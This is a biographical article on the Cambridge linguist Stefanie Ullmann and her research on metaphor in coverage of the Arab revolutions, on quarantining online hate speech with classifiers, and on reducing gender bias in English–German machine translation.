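# Stefanie Ullmann: linguist and researcher on the ethics of language technology

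## Training, Cambridge posts and collaborators

Stefanie Ullmann is a linguist at the University of Cambridge who works on harmful language online and on bias in software that processes language. She is best known for three pieces of research, most of it joint: a proposal to quarantine suspected hate speech until the recipient decides whether to see it, a study of gender bias in machine translation, and an edited book on counterspeech, which means answering hateful or false speech instead of deleting it. Her most recent listed post, in CSaP's *Dr Stefanie Ullmann* as it stood in August 2026, is research associate at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge centre that studies digital technology and power. (CSaP is the university's Centre for Science and Policy, which connects researchers with policymakers.)

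### Marburg and the language of the Arab revolutions

According to CSaP, Ullmann studied English linguistics and web technology at the University of Marburg in Germany and then completed a doctorate in linguistics. In *Stefanie Ullmann*, an interview for the website of Eddington, a Cambridge district, she named Noam Chomsky as an early influence, both for his linguistics and for his criticism of politics and the media. Linguistics appealed to her partly because she had not come across it at school. She then moved to cognitive linguistics, which treats language as evidence of how people think, and in particular to the study of metaphor.

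Her doctorate examined how politicians and journalists talked about the Arab revolutions of 2011. She built a corpus, a searchable collection of texts, with more than 11 million words from media outlets and major political speeches. She told Eddington that she had asked what the metaphors in it meant, how to group them, and how they influence the way people think about events. Routledge published the resulting book in August 2021, with a 2022 copyright date.

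To allow comparison, Ullmann (2022) grouped the media texts in the corpus for *Discourses of the Arab Revolutions in Media and Politics* by type of outlet, liberal or conservative for the United States and for Britain, and independent or state-owned for the Middle East and North Africa. The political texts came from the same three regions, with Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria treated separately.

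Corpus linguistics, the first of her methods, is the study of language by searching collections of texts with software. A program can count how often a word occurs and list its collocates, the words that often appear near it. Because counts are a poor guide to what a speaker is doing with a word, Ullmann combined them with critical discourse analysis, the close reading of texts to see how their wording serves power and ideology. In CRASSH's interview *Discourses of the Arab Revolutions in Media and Politics*, she explained that the searches make the study systematic and the close reading gives a more nuanced picture of usage.

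She searched for metaphors. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson proposed in 1980 that a metaphor is a habit of thought as much as a figure of speech. In their account, people understand one thing, such as a revolution, through the structure of another, such as a season or an illness. People who accept the comparison tend to accept its implications too, which linguists call entailments. For example, calling a revolution a spring implies that the dictatorship was a winter, that growth will come on its own, and that the weather may turn again.

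Metaphors of this kind are easy to overlook because they are so common. Ullmann illustrates this in her introduction with two quotations, one from Chomsky and one from the *Guardian* of 26 July 2013. She finds at least nine metaphors in their combined sixty-three words, including a shock wave, a country in flames and a growing shadow.

At the scale of the whole corpus she worked in two stages. She looked first for metaphorical patterns, sorted the expressions by the domain they drew on, and counted them. She then read expressions in context to judge their semantic prosody, the favourable or unfavourable colouring that a word picks up from its usual company. The first stage yielded more than 74,000 metaphorical expressions, roughly one for every 150 words, and all of them fell into nine domains:

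- seasons, plants and fruit
- birth, pregnancy and family
- natural forces and disasters
- contagious diseases and healthy or unhealthy bodies
- buildings and foundations
- journeys
- possessions, products and goods
- bounded spaces and substances in containers
- morality and immorality

The disease metaphors show why Ullmann needed the second stage. She found that speakers also used them approvingly. Western politicians in particular talked of democracy, peace and change "spreading". Detecting this approval requires reading the surrounding words. A researcher who only counted the metaphors might class them all as hostile to the protests, because infections are unwelcome.

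Arguably, "spread" need not suggest disease, since news and butter spread too. Totals like 74,000 depend on many decisions by the analyst about how to classify such words. Ullmann was aware of this difficulty, and one section of the book discusses whether words such as "spill" and "pour" belong with water or with substances in a container.

A related chapter applied the same approach to political speeches. Its title, *Today, the long Arab winter has begun to thaw* (Ullmann, 2020), echoes a line that Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, used at a forum in Washington on 12 April 2011, as RFE/RL reported. Ullmann found that politicians of very different backgrounds used the same metaphors but stressed different implications to fit their own positions. For example, supporters of the revolutions described the protests as a newborn child and likened attempts to end them to abortion.

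Ullmann told CRASSH that she had struggled with the most famous of these metaphors, "Arab Spring", a label that people in the affected countries had rejected from the beginning. To Western audiences it suggested a natural awakening, while regimes were putting the protests down by force and Libya and Syria slid into civil war. She also said that she wanted to give an objective account of the coverage. That aim is slightly in tension with her criticism of the label, since critical discourse analysis assumes that wording is ideological and the analyst has to decide which wordings mislead. Readers can use the counts and regional comparisons to check her judgement.

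Ullmann's corpus can show how journalists and politicians framed the revolutions. She did not test readers or listeners, so she relied on other people's research to explain how the framing affected them. That research had found that people remember metaphors better than exact wording and keep using them when they think about the topic again.

### The Giving Voice team

In 2018 Ullmann moved to Cambridge as a postdoctoral research associate at CRASSH, the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. Her project, Giving Voice to Digital Democracies, began that October and studied the social impact of AI systems that communicate in language. The Humanities and Social Change International Foundation funded it.

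When CRASSH introduced the team, Ian Roberts was principal investigator, and Bill Byrne and Ann Copestake were co-investigators. Marcus Tomalin was senior research associate, and Shauna Concannon held the other postdoctoral post. Tomalin is an engineer and Byrne a machine translation researcher, so the project had people who could build and retrain language systems as well as criticise them. Ullmann's later publications depended on that expertise. She wrote the quarantine proposal with Tomalin, and he, Byrne and Concannon were among her co-authors on the translation study, which involved further training a working translation model.

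When CRASSH interviewed her at the start of the project, Ullmann said she was most excited by its attention to the "ethical and moral concerns" that research on language-based AI too often left aside. She argued that young people were growing up surrounded by information technology and social media, and would probably take both for granted as "trusted companions". She wanted an ethical framework for developers, policymakers and users. Her earlier work had examined the function of language in political and social conflict, and she now hoped to study that function in systems that produce or carry language.

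Some years into the post, Ullmann told Eddington that she had felt isolated during her doctorate, but at CRASSH she shared an office with other postdocs and visiting fellows. The linguists, engineers and computer scientists on her team also worked with philosophers, psychologists and social scientists. She said that computer science and engineering students were often unaware of the harm their code might do. When she told them about gender bias in machine translation, they were surprised and keen to do something about it.

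The Hrant Dink Foundation invited Ullmann to an event in Istanbul on combating hate speech in Turkey. People there asked her what to do when the government itself wants hate speech and hires people who are good at producing it. She told Eddington that she had not considered this before, because she had been lucky enough not to live in an authoritarian country. This is surprising, since her doctorate covered the rhetoric of authoritarian governments. The question also raises a difficulty for any remedy that relies on the state to regulate what people post.

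### The Minderoo Centre and Darwin College

Ullmann's next affiliation was with the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which CRASSH also hosts. In May 2024 the centre listed her as an affiliate in *Stefanie Ullmann*. The University of Cambridge's *The codemakers*, dated 24 January 2025, described her as a linguist who works at the centre.

A lecture series at Darwin College, the Cambridge college that lists Ullmann in its Fellows Directory, prompted that article. Every year since 1986, the college has held a series of public lectures on a single theme. Ullmann and Alan Blackwell, Professor of Interdisciplinary Design at the university's Computer Laboratory, curated the 2025 series and chose "Codes". Blackwell thought of the theme while writing a book about AI. He had noticed how much computing was shaping society, even though people regard ethical codes, legal codes and codes of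 conduct as far more important.

Ullmann said of the theme that people tend to think of codes in terms of computers, when the word covers much more. Darwin College lists eight lectures, held from 24 January to 14 March 2025. Their subjects included the human genome, mathematics, and the under-representation of women online, which the broadcaster Sandi Toksvig spoke about. Maya Youssef, a musician who came to Britain from Syria after the civil war broke out, played the qanun, a stringed instrument. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh, closed the series with a lecture on human values and AI.

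One speaker, the Lancaster linguist Paul Baker, lectured on Polari, a coded language that gay men used in the 1950s to recognise one another. Ullmann told the university that much of his work had informed her doctoral research, and she singled out his studies of how politicians and the media represent vulnerable communities. Baker has written widely on combining corpus searches with discourse analysis, as she did to study the Arab revolutions. The series drew audiences of up to 600 in the hall, according to Darwin College's *Darwinian Summer 2025* (2025), and thousands more watched each lecture online.

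### AI4Trust

Ullmann's post at the Minderoo Centre was on AI4Trust, a European Union project that built software to help fact-checkers find and assess disinformation. According to its coordinator, the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) in Trento, the project ran from 1 January 2023 to 28 February 2026. The EU contributed 5.95 million euros. Seventeen organisations in eleven countries took part, including universities, software developers, newsrooms and fact-checking groups.

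The partners produced two main tools, which one of them, the Global Disinformation Index, describes in *AI4TRUST* (2026). The Toolbox lets a user examine a single text, image, recording or video, for instance to detect a deepfake or check whether a picture matches the claim attached to it. The Monitoring Dashboard continuously collects material from online platforms, combines the results of several detectors into one risk score, and passes high-risk items to people for review.

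The detectors varied a good deal in quality. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, lists an equal error rate of 0.78% on a standard benchmark for the best audio deepfake detector. This means that when the detector is set so that its false alarm and miss rates are equal, both are below 1%. The tool that looked for 39 signals of manipulation in written text, across eight languages, had an F1 score of about 56%. F1 combines the share of a tool's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the low text score is a strong reason to keep a human reviewer in the process.

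The project also had limited access to data. X (formerly Twitter) rejected the consortium's formal application in April 2024 because the research did not solely contribute to understanding "systemic risks", the condition for access under EU law. Meta refused in December 2024 because it regarded a detection tool built on its data as a derivative work, which its terms prohibit. The Global Disinformation Index, which had a stake in the matter because it built the system behind the risk score, takes these refusals as evidence that platforms are in effect deciding for themselves which research qualifies. Without X or Meta's platforms, the project had to draw its material from YouTube, Telegram, Bluesky and online news, so its monitoring tool misses a large part of public conversation.

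When the project started, the Minderoo Centre announced in *Minderoo Centre join international AI4Trust team to tackle online misinformation* (2023) that Cambridge would lead the work on policy and human-centred AI. *Building tools to combat mis- and disinformation* (2024) described the centre's task as policy and social science research to ensure that the tool worked for its users. The consortium interviewed prospective users and held design sessions with them to learn what would lead them to trust an automated warning. It also tested the platform with 206 people, including journalists, fact-checkers, policy experts and students. CORDIS does not specify which partners did this fieldwork.

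Ullmann's own contribution is harder to establish. In 2023 and 2024 the centre named Gina Neff, Hugo Leal and Stefanie Felsberger as the Cambridge researchers, which suggests that Ullmann joined later. She did not write or co-write any of the eleven publications listed in CORDIS's *AI-based-technologies for trustworthy solutions against disinformation*, but that list is far from complete, since the consortium counts 56 scientific papers on its analysis tools alone. CSaP credits her with co-developing a quarantining tool, methods for reducing bias in translation and a counterspeech generator, and the first two date from her years on Giving Voice.

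Her present position is uncertain for a similar reason. CSaP still listed her as working on AI4Trust in August 2026, six months after the project's end date. Darwin College's *Dr Stefanie Ullmann* still listed her in the Giving Voice post in July 2026, and CSaP did the same as late as November 2025, ten months after the university had placed her at the Minderoo Centre. These directories evidently lag behind events. The latest listing is evidence of a research post at the Minderoo Centre, but it does not show whether that post outlasted AI4Trust or what project she has worked on since February 2026.

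## Quarantining online hate speech

Ullmann and Tomalin (2019), in *Quarantining online hate speech*, proposed that social media platforms hold back a post that software flags as probable hate speech until the recipient decides what to do with it. Their article went online in October 2019 and appeared in the 2020 volume of *Ethics and Information Technology*. It describes a design but reports no trial of it. Their case depended on detection software becoming reliable, which they did not think it was yet.

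### Too little, too late

In 2019 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube relied mainly on user complaints to moderate posts. A user reported an offensive post, a moderator compared it with the company's rules, and the company removed it or left it up. Ullmann and Tomalin call this approach "Too Little Too Late", because the target has already read the post by the time anyone acts. Moderators also have to read these posts, and Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators.

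Their ethical reasoning comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who gives an action's effect on its recipient at least as much weight as the decision of the person who acts. This puts the focus on the target of hate speech, whereas arguments about it often centre on the speaker and who may silence them. For the target, a system that deletes an insult after they have read it has failed, even if the moderators applied the rules fairly. The paper quotes the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who compared hearing a racial slur to a slap in the face because the injury is immediate.

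Later research supports the "too little" part of the complaint. According to the Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* (2025), the Oxford researcher Manuel Tonneau found that Twitter rarely enforced the removal of hate speech.

### The malware analogy

Security software has quarantined suspicious files since the late 1980s. Ullmann and Tomalin give the example of a Microsoft email filter that scores each message for spam. An administrator can have it send anything that scores, say, five or more to a holding area, where the message stays for 15 days before deletion. They regard hate speech as another form of deliberate online harm, and point out that bots produce some of it. Their version works as follows:

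1. The sender submits a post.
2. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, assesses the post before anyone else sees it.
3. If the classifier finds no hate speech, the post appears as usual. Otherwise the platform holds it.
4. The recipient gets an alert with the sender's name, the suspected type of hate speech and a reading on a dial called the Hate O'Meter.
5. The recipient decides whether to read the post and, after reading it, whether to let it appear.

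The analogy is weakest at the second step. An engineer can usually confirm that a file is malicious by running it on an isolated machine. No such test exists for a sentence, because the same words may be abuse from a stranger and a joke from a friend. Still, holding a post makes the classifier's mistakes easier to reverse than deleting it would.

### Three versions of the design

Ullmann and Tomalin describe three of the many ways to apply this process and compare them by "friction", designers' term for anything that slows a user down. Companies usually try to remove friction, but Ullmann and Tomalin think some is useful here, since a sender who keeps triggering alerts may tire of posting hate speech.

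| Method | Who gets an alert | Who must consent | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartite | The sender and the direct recipient | Both, before anyone else can see the post | Lowest in total, because it affects two people |
| Multipartite | The sender, the direct recipient and everyone else who comes across the post | The sender and recipient before it appears, then each other user before reading it | Highest in total, because it affects everyone |
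| Elective | Users who have asked for protection from that type of hate speech | Each of those users, before reading it | Each user chooses |

Suppose Dan comments on a video by Amira, a Muslim baker: "Muslims should leave this town before someone makes them." The comment contains no slur, but the classifier flags it as religious hatred.

Under the Bipartite Method, Dan gets a warning first. The title of Tomalin's magazine article about the idea, *Are you sure you want to post it?*, is a question to the sender. If Dan confirms, Amira gets her alert. If she refuses, the comment never appears. If she agrees, perhaps because she wants people to see what she puts up with, everyone else reads it without warning.

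The Multipartite Method adds a step for Priya, who is reading the comments under Amira's video. Even after Dan and Amira have both agreed, Priya sees an alert in place of the comment and has to click to read it.

With the Elective Method, the outcome depends on each user's settings. Amira has asked for protection from religious hatred, so she gets an alert. Priya has asked for protection only from racist posts, so she sees the comment immediately. Ullmann and Tomalin describe what each user sees but do not say whether Amira's refusal would still keep the comment off her page. They add that users could still ask the company to remove the post.

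Some evidence suggests that people who receive a lot of abuse want this kind of control. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 activists in Germany three times about an imaginary filter for Instagram. All 40 had experienced hate speech. Their top-ranked feature for comments in general was choosing whether the filter removes detected hate speech, blurs it, puts a warning over it or moves it to a "review later" folder. Approving each comment on their own posts, which is closer to the Bipartite Method, came sixth of nine. None of the activists had used the filter, and they had more reason than most people to want one.

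Holding back a message can also hide something its target needs to know. One participant in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of filters for abuse aimed at disabled people, worried that a filter would conceal death threats that someone ought to report. Dan's comment comes close to a threat, and Amira might delete it unread. Other participants said they would be too curious not to view a hidden comment, and a couple wanted no button for viewing it.

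### When sender and recipient agree

Ullmann and Tomalin themselves raise the hardest case, in which a neo-Nazi wants to post antisemitic material on another neo-Nazi's public page. Both get an alert and consent. In a variant, the first neo-Nazi posts on his own page and is his own recipient. Under the Bipartite Method, the material then reaches every visitor to the page without warning.

Their answer is to use one of the other two methods, so that bystanders can get their own alerts. This helps bystanders who would rather not read the post, but not the people it attacks if other bystanders read it and agree. The design treats hate speech mainly as an injury to the reader. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose book *The Harm in Hate Speech* they cite, argues that it also undermines a minority's assurance that others will treat its members as equals. A warning does little to prevent that harm,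 because any reader can click through it.

Friction is unlikely to deter two committed extremists, and the alerts might even help them. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) reports design workshops about a phone keyboard that would discourage toxic messages as people typed them. Participants feared that some users would use it to learn how to evade detection, or would turn hate into a game. A dial that rates hatefulness could encourage people to compete for the top score. Tomalin and Ullmann accept part of this objection. In a December 2019 University of Cambridge news story, *Online hate speech could be contained like a computer virus, say researchers*, they said there would always be an arms race between hate speech and systems for limiting it.

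### How well software detects hate speech

All three methods depend on the classifier. The article cites a 2017 system by Thomas Davidson and colleagues that sorted 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. It correctly identified 91% of the offensive tweets but only 60% of the hate speech. Ullmann and Tomalin call the second figure slightly better than chance. That is harsh, because random guessing among three categories would find only about a third of the hate speech. Still, a quarantine that misses four in ten hateful posts would protect people poorly.

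Detection has improved greatly since then. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on 3,728 short English test cases. All four scored between 95% and 97% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases cleared.

These averages do not show how much detection varies by the group targeted. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. One model's miss rate for hateful sentences was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other six groups, and a second model's was 4.4 points higher. The first model classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found detection weakest for women.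 It tested eight open models, older and less capable than the best of 2026, and measured how often each scored a hateful item above a harmless one. The average was 57% for women and 69% for LGBTQ+ people, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wang and Song then gave the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women did not close, and one model missed more hatred of immigrants because the definition did not mention them. Ullmann and Tomalin had noticed the same omission in UK law, where being an immigrant is not a protected characteristic, so threats against immigrants may not strictly count as hate speech. The definition used for a quarantine therefore greatly affects whom it protects.

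Accuracy on test sentences is also a poor guide to the number of false alarms, because hate speech is rare in ordinary conversation. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 random tweets from a single day, and on average 0.7% were hateful. They measured how well detection models ranked hateful posts above the rest, on a scale where 100% is perfect. The models averaged 87.2% on test sentences and 9.4% on the real tweets. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and some were small, so current systems may well do better.

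Even a much better classifier would flag mostly harmless posts, because hate speech is rare. If it were right 95% of the time about both hateful and harmless posts, then out of 100,000 typical posts, 700 of them hateful, it would correctly flag 665 and wrongly flag 4,965, more than seven false alarms for every real case. But if an MP under attack used the same classifier, and one in five of her messages were hateful, then out of 1,000 messages it would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag only 40. A quarantine that annoyed most people could be well worth having for her, which is a good reason to prefer the Elective Method.

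The false alarms are not evenly distributed either. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, all of which too readily flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. One of Wang and Song's models wrongly flagged 27 of 173 test cases that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Such mistakes are particularly awkward for the Bipartite Method. If Priya quotes Dan's words on his page to condemn them and her reply is wrongly flagged, Dan, as the recipient, can stop it from appearing.

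Coded language causes the opposite error. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services missed too much hate speech that avoids slurs and group names, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. Ullmann and Tomalin recognised the problem in 2019, citing a homophobic tweet whose only suspicious word, "gay", is harmless in most contexts, and Islamic State's use of upbeat phrases like "brothers rise up" to recruit. Ullmann told the University of Cambridge that the team was looking at whole sentence structures, and that user profiles and posting histories could help too. Those would supply context, but a person's past posts could then count against a new one.

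The authors also concede that their design covers only text. They describe a misogynistic meme from 2013 whose caption seems innocuous without the picture, so no text-based detector of the time would have caught it. Many current models can process images and text together, which removes the basic technical obstacle, but they must still interpret the combination correctly.

### The severity meter

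The Hate O'Meter runs from 0 (not harmful at all) to 1 (extremely harmful). Ullmann and Tomalin write that the reading can easily come from the classifier's confidence score. But that score measures how sure the classifier is that a post is hate speech, and a post can clearly be hate speech without being especially harmful. A crude insult full of slurs is easy to recognise and might score 0.99, while a veiled death threat might score 0.55 despite being much more serious. A recipient who relied on these readings would then open the threat rather than the insult.

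A high score from a real model does not always mean that a post is hateful. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful, and found that on average almost a third were offensive but not hateful. A model's confidence is not always a good guide to its accuracy either. One of Wang and Song's models made 84% of its errors with at least 90% confidence.

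Ullmann and Tomalin do not argue for treating confidence as severity, and the university's news story uses the same score for both. The story also suggests that users could set the meter like a sensitivity dial. That use makes more sense, because a user can reasonably decide how sure the software should be before it holds a message. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey that recommends quarantining as a flexible option, lists severity and confidence as separate information for the recipient. Measuring severity separately would require training examples that people had rated for harm.

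### The prototype

CSaP says Ullmann co-developed a quarantining tool, which is accurate if "tool" means a prototype. By December 2019, Tomalin's laboratory had raised detection accuracy to 80%, and Ullmann was collecting verified hate speech to train the classifier. The team planned to have a prototype ready in early 2020.

On 5 May 2020, CRASSH's *Tackling the problem of online hate speech* announced an app for Android phones. Nicholas Foong, a fourth-year engineering student supervised by Tomalin, had built the app and a new detection system. The app blurs suspect posts in a simulated social media feed until the user chooses to read them. It takes up 9 megabytes and works without an internet connection, so it can check messages without sending them elsewhere. Foong said the system correctly identified up to 91% of offensive posts, but this figure is hard to interpret because he did not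 give a false alarm rate.

The app demonstrates only part of the design. Software on the recipient's phone can blur a message, but it cannot warn the sender or hide the message from other people without the platform's cooperation. CRASSH described no trial with users and no connection to a live platform, and no later release or test is known. Ullmann presented the tool in a seminar at Cambridge's computer science department in February 2025. In her abstract, she said she would discuss its shortcomings and the further development it needed.

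### Free speech, blocking and deletion

Ullmann and Tomalin present quarantining as a middle way between permitting hate speech and deleting it, intended to protect both the sender and the recipient. They call the sender's freedom to write "positive liberty" and the recipient's freedom to choose what to receive "negative liberty", borrowing both terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin used "negative liberty" for freedom from interference, so the term would fit the sender at least as well.

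Tomalin told the university that the system "doesn't stop people posting or viewing what they like". This is true of the Elective Method if it controls only what each user sees, but not of the Bipartite Method, in which one recipient's refusal hides a public comment from everybody. A politician could use this to hide a critic's comment that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

CRASSH went further and claimed that with quarantining, companies and governments need not decide which messages are acceptable. Recipients would make more of the decisions, but the company would still choose the definition of hate speech, the training examples and the score at which the platform holds a post.

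In the abstract for her seminar *Designing Counter Strategies against Online Harms*, Ullmann (2025) objected that reporting and blocking are reactive, involve unethical human labour and "impose censorship". The censorship charge is plausible when a report leads to deletion, which removes a post for every reader, but it is much weaker for blocking. If Amira blocks Dan, she stops receiving his messages, but he can still speak to others. That restricts him less than a Bipartite refusal would. A better objection to blocking is that it usually comes after the first attack and also cuts off a person's harmless messages.

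*Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) found that some users objected even to purely personal filters on free speech grounds, although such filters leave everyone else free to post and read. These users thought that people should be more open-minded. That is a view about how people should use their freedom, and it doesn't give anyone a right to Amira's attention.

### User controls in the Online Safety Act

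British law now contains something similar to the Elective Method. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain large platforms, known as Category 1 services, to offer adults optional controls over some kinds of lawful content, including abuse and incitement to hatred on grounds of race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment. The controls must either make users less likely to encounter such content or alert them to it.

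The alert option is close to what Ullmann and Tomalin proposed, but these duties do not require platforms to warn the sender, and they do not let the recipient keep a post from other readers. The duties also apply only to adults, whereas Ullmann and Tomalin suggested that parents could set a child's level of protection and use a password to review held posts. They cited the government's 2019 white paper on online harms, which led to the Act, but the similarity alone is no evidence that their proposal influenced the Act.

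The duties depend on a register of Category 1 services, which the regulator, Ofcom, had not published by the end of 2025. At that time, Ofcom planned to publish it in July 2026.

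## Reducing gender bias in machine translation

An English speaker can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's gender, but a German speaker normally has to choose between *Arzt*, the masculine word, and *Ärztin*, the feminine one. A program that translates "The doctor had been busy" into German must therefore choose a gender that the English sentence doesn't specify. Ullmann told Eddington in 2022 that it would most likely pick the masculine.

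Other sentences do indicate the person's gender. Danielle Saunders, then a doctoral student in engineering at Cambridge, studied such cases with Bill Byrne of the Giving Voice team. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) includes the example "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy". A human translator would infer that "she" is the doctor and use the feminine German word *Ärztin*. Translation programs often missed such clues. When Saunders and Byrne's own system translated "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty", it made the developer masculine and changed "she" to *er* ("he"). Defaulting to the masculine is debatable when the English is ambiguous, but here it is a mistranslation.

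Ullmann joined this research as a co-author of *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation* (2021), with Tomalin, Byrne, Concannon and Saunders. The paper argues firmly for correcting gender bias in the system after training, rather than removing it from the training data. A note at the end credits Ullmann with analysing the training data, Saunders with building the systems, Concannon with the reference list and Tomalin with the first draft. All five contributed to the study's design.

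### What the training data contained

A neural translation system learns from paired sentences in two languages. The Cambridge system had 17.2 million English–German pairs, from sources that ranged from web pages to translations of the Bible. Ullmann searched a random 5% sample, about 23 million words in each language. The English half contained "he" 38,990 times and "she" 11,068 times, and "chairman" 870 times against 20 for "chairwoman". The German words for occupations were lopsided too:

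| Occupation | Masculine form | Feminine form | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 451 | 6 | 75 to 1 |
| Physicist | 131 | 3 | 44 to 1 |
| Architect | 669 | 19 | 35 to 1 |
| Doctor | 853 | 35 | 24 to 1 |
| Politician | 544 | 27 | 20 to 1 |
| Teacher | 1,125 | 147 | 8 to 1 |
| Nurse | 7 | 64 | 1 to 9 |

(The paper's text says that *Arzt* was 38 times as common as *Ärztin*, but its own counts give about 24.)

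Women made up 45.5% of Germany's doctors in 2014, so the sample does not reflect the profession's gender balance. Part of the gap comes from grammar, because German writers often use the masculine for anyone in an occupation. The 853 uses of *Arzt* therefore do not all refer to men, and the published counts do not separate generic uses from references to men. The system learns to pair "doctor" with *Arzt* in both cases.

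Some female words were more common than their male counterparts, but this did not make the data fairer. "Girl" appeared 2,365 times and "boy" 820 times, but the adjectives most strongly associated with "girl" included "naked", "hot" and "nude", probably because of the web pages in the corpus. Ullmann also found that *Frau* was far more frequent than "woman". She had to compare the paired sentences to learn that the German word, which has several meanings, corresponded to "Mrs" in about a quarter of cases. A program that balances the two sexes by counting words in only one language would miss such differences in the other.

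Ullmann (2022) returned to the analysis in her own chapter for *Artificial Intelligence and Its Discontents*, edited by Ariane Hanemaayer, where she discussed it alongside both proposals for ethical AI guidelines and the team's experiments. She also presented it in a Darwin College seminar, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation Systems* (2023).

### Balancing the data before training

Correcting the data by hand was not feasible, because at five seconds a sentence, one person would need five and a half years of nonstop work. The team therefore tried three automatic methods, trained a new system on each version of the data, and compared the results on two measures.

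BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rates output from 0 to 100 by how closely its words and their order match a human translation. Even human translators rarely score 100, since a sentence usually has several good translations. The team calculated BLEU scores on about 3,000 pairs of news sentences.

The second measure was accuracy on WinoMT, a test of grammatical gender that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure". Each mentions two people and uses a pronoun for one of them. Software finds the word for that person in the translation and checks its gender. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences where that gender is correct, and a system that made everyone masculine would score about 50%.

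In the table below, the first three methods changed the data before training, and the last three gave the finished system some further training.

| System | BLEU | WinoMT accuracy | Masculine translations per feminine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1% | 3.4 |
| Downsampling | 38.2 | 47.9% | 7.1 |
| Upsampling | 40.4 | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 41.1 | 59.1% | 3.4 |
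| Adaptation | 40.8 | 78.3% | 1.3 |
| Adaptation without the test's occupations | 40.6 | 71.2% | 1.7 |
| Adaptation that limits forgetting | 42.2 | 74.2% | 1.6 |

For downsampling, the team deleted every sentence pair whose English side did not mention as many males as females, which left 15.5 million pairs. This made the results much worse, because a sentence can be balanced in English but masculine in German. "Engineers say", for example, contains no gendered word, so the team kept it, but its translation, *Ingenieure sagen*, uses the masculine. The deletions also removed some of the few feminine forms the system could have learned from.

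Upsampling duplicates sentences until the English totals match. It was the only one of the three to raise accuracy, by 1.9 percentage points, but BLEU fell by 2.3 points. It also increased stereotyping. The original system was 13.4 points more accurate when a person's gender fitted the stereotype for the job, and upsampling widened this gap to 17.5 points. The researchers think this happened because the system was trained repeatedly on the same sentences about women and learned the traditional roles in them more firmly.

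Counterfactual augmentation adds sentences with the genders swapped. A program turns "He is a doctor" into "She is a doctor", and the new sentence needs a German translation. It wasn't practical to have people translate millions of these sentences, so the team used their original system, which had the bias they wanted to remove. If it rendered the new sentence with the masculine *Arzt*, a system trained on the supposedly corrected data would learn the same mistake.

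### Correcting the finished system

Domain adaptation means giving a trained system further training on a small set of examples from one field, such as medicine or law. Saunders and Byrne had the idea of treating gender-balanced language as one of these fields. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version of the sentence "The [profession] finished [his/her] work" for each of 194 professions, then translated the 388 sentences by machine and checked the translations by hand. The 2021 paper reused their method and main German results.

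Training on these sentences took less than a minute and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 78.3%. However, 86 of the professions also appeared in WinoMT, so the system might have just learned the test's vocabulary. As a control, the researchers replaced the sentences containing those professions with ones like "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still reached 71.2%, so about three-fifths of the gain did not depend on the shared words. The control was not quite complete, since it excluded only exact matches in English. "Doctor" could stay in the training set if the test had only "physician", although both can become *Arzt* or *Ärztin* in German.

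The cost was a drop of about two BLEU points. A neural network that trains on narrow new material tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and Byrne limited this with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

new loss = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Here L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new sentences, θⱼ is the current value of one of the network's weights, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original system. Fⱼ estimates how important that weight is to the original system, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Unimportant weights can then change with little penalty, while changes to important ones add more to the loss. With the penalty, BLEU fell by only half a point and accuracy still rose to 74.2%.

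Saunders and Ullmann described the method for general readers in *Online translators are sexist*, a March 2021 article for The Conversation, and compared it to an afternoon of gender-sensitivity training at work. They wrote that the method improved accuracy about nine times as much as retraining on balanced data. That fits the version with the largest gain, which improved accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 1.9 for upsampling. The version that best preserved translation quality gained about seven times as much as upsampling, and the control gained about six times as much.

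The 2021 paper's subtitle states that domain adaptation is better than data debiasing, but the comparison changes two things at once, because the adapted systems got their extra training after the main training and also used sentences that people had checked. Saunders and Byrne's earlier experiments help separate the two. Adapting the finished system on a balanced set of machine-made counterfactual sentences barely lowered BLEU, but accuracy reached only 64.0%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from the carefully made examples, while correcting the system afterwards mainly protects translation quality and saves time.

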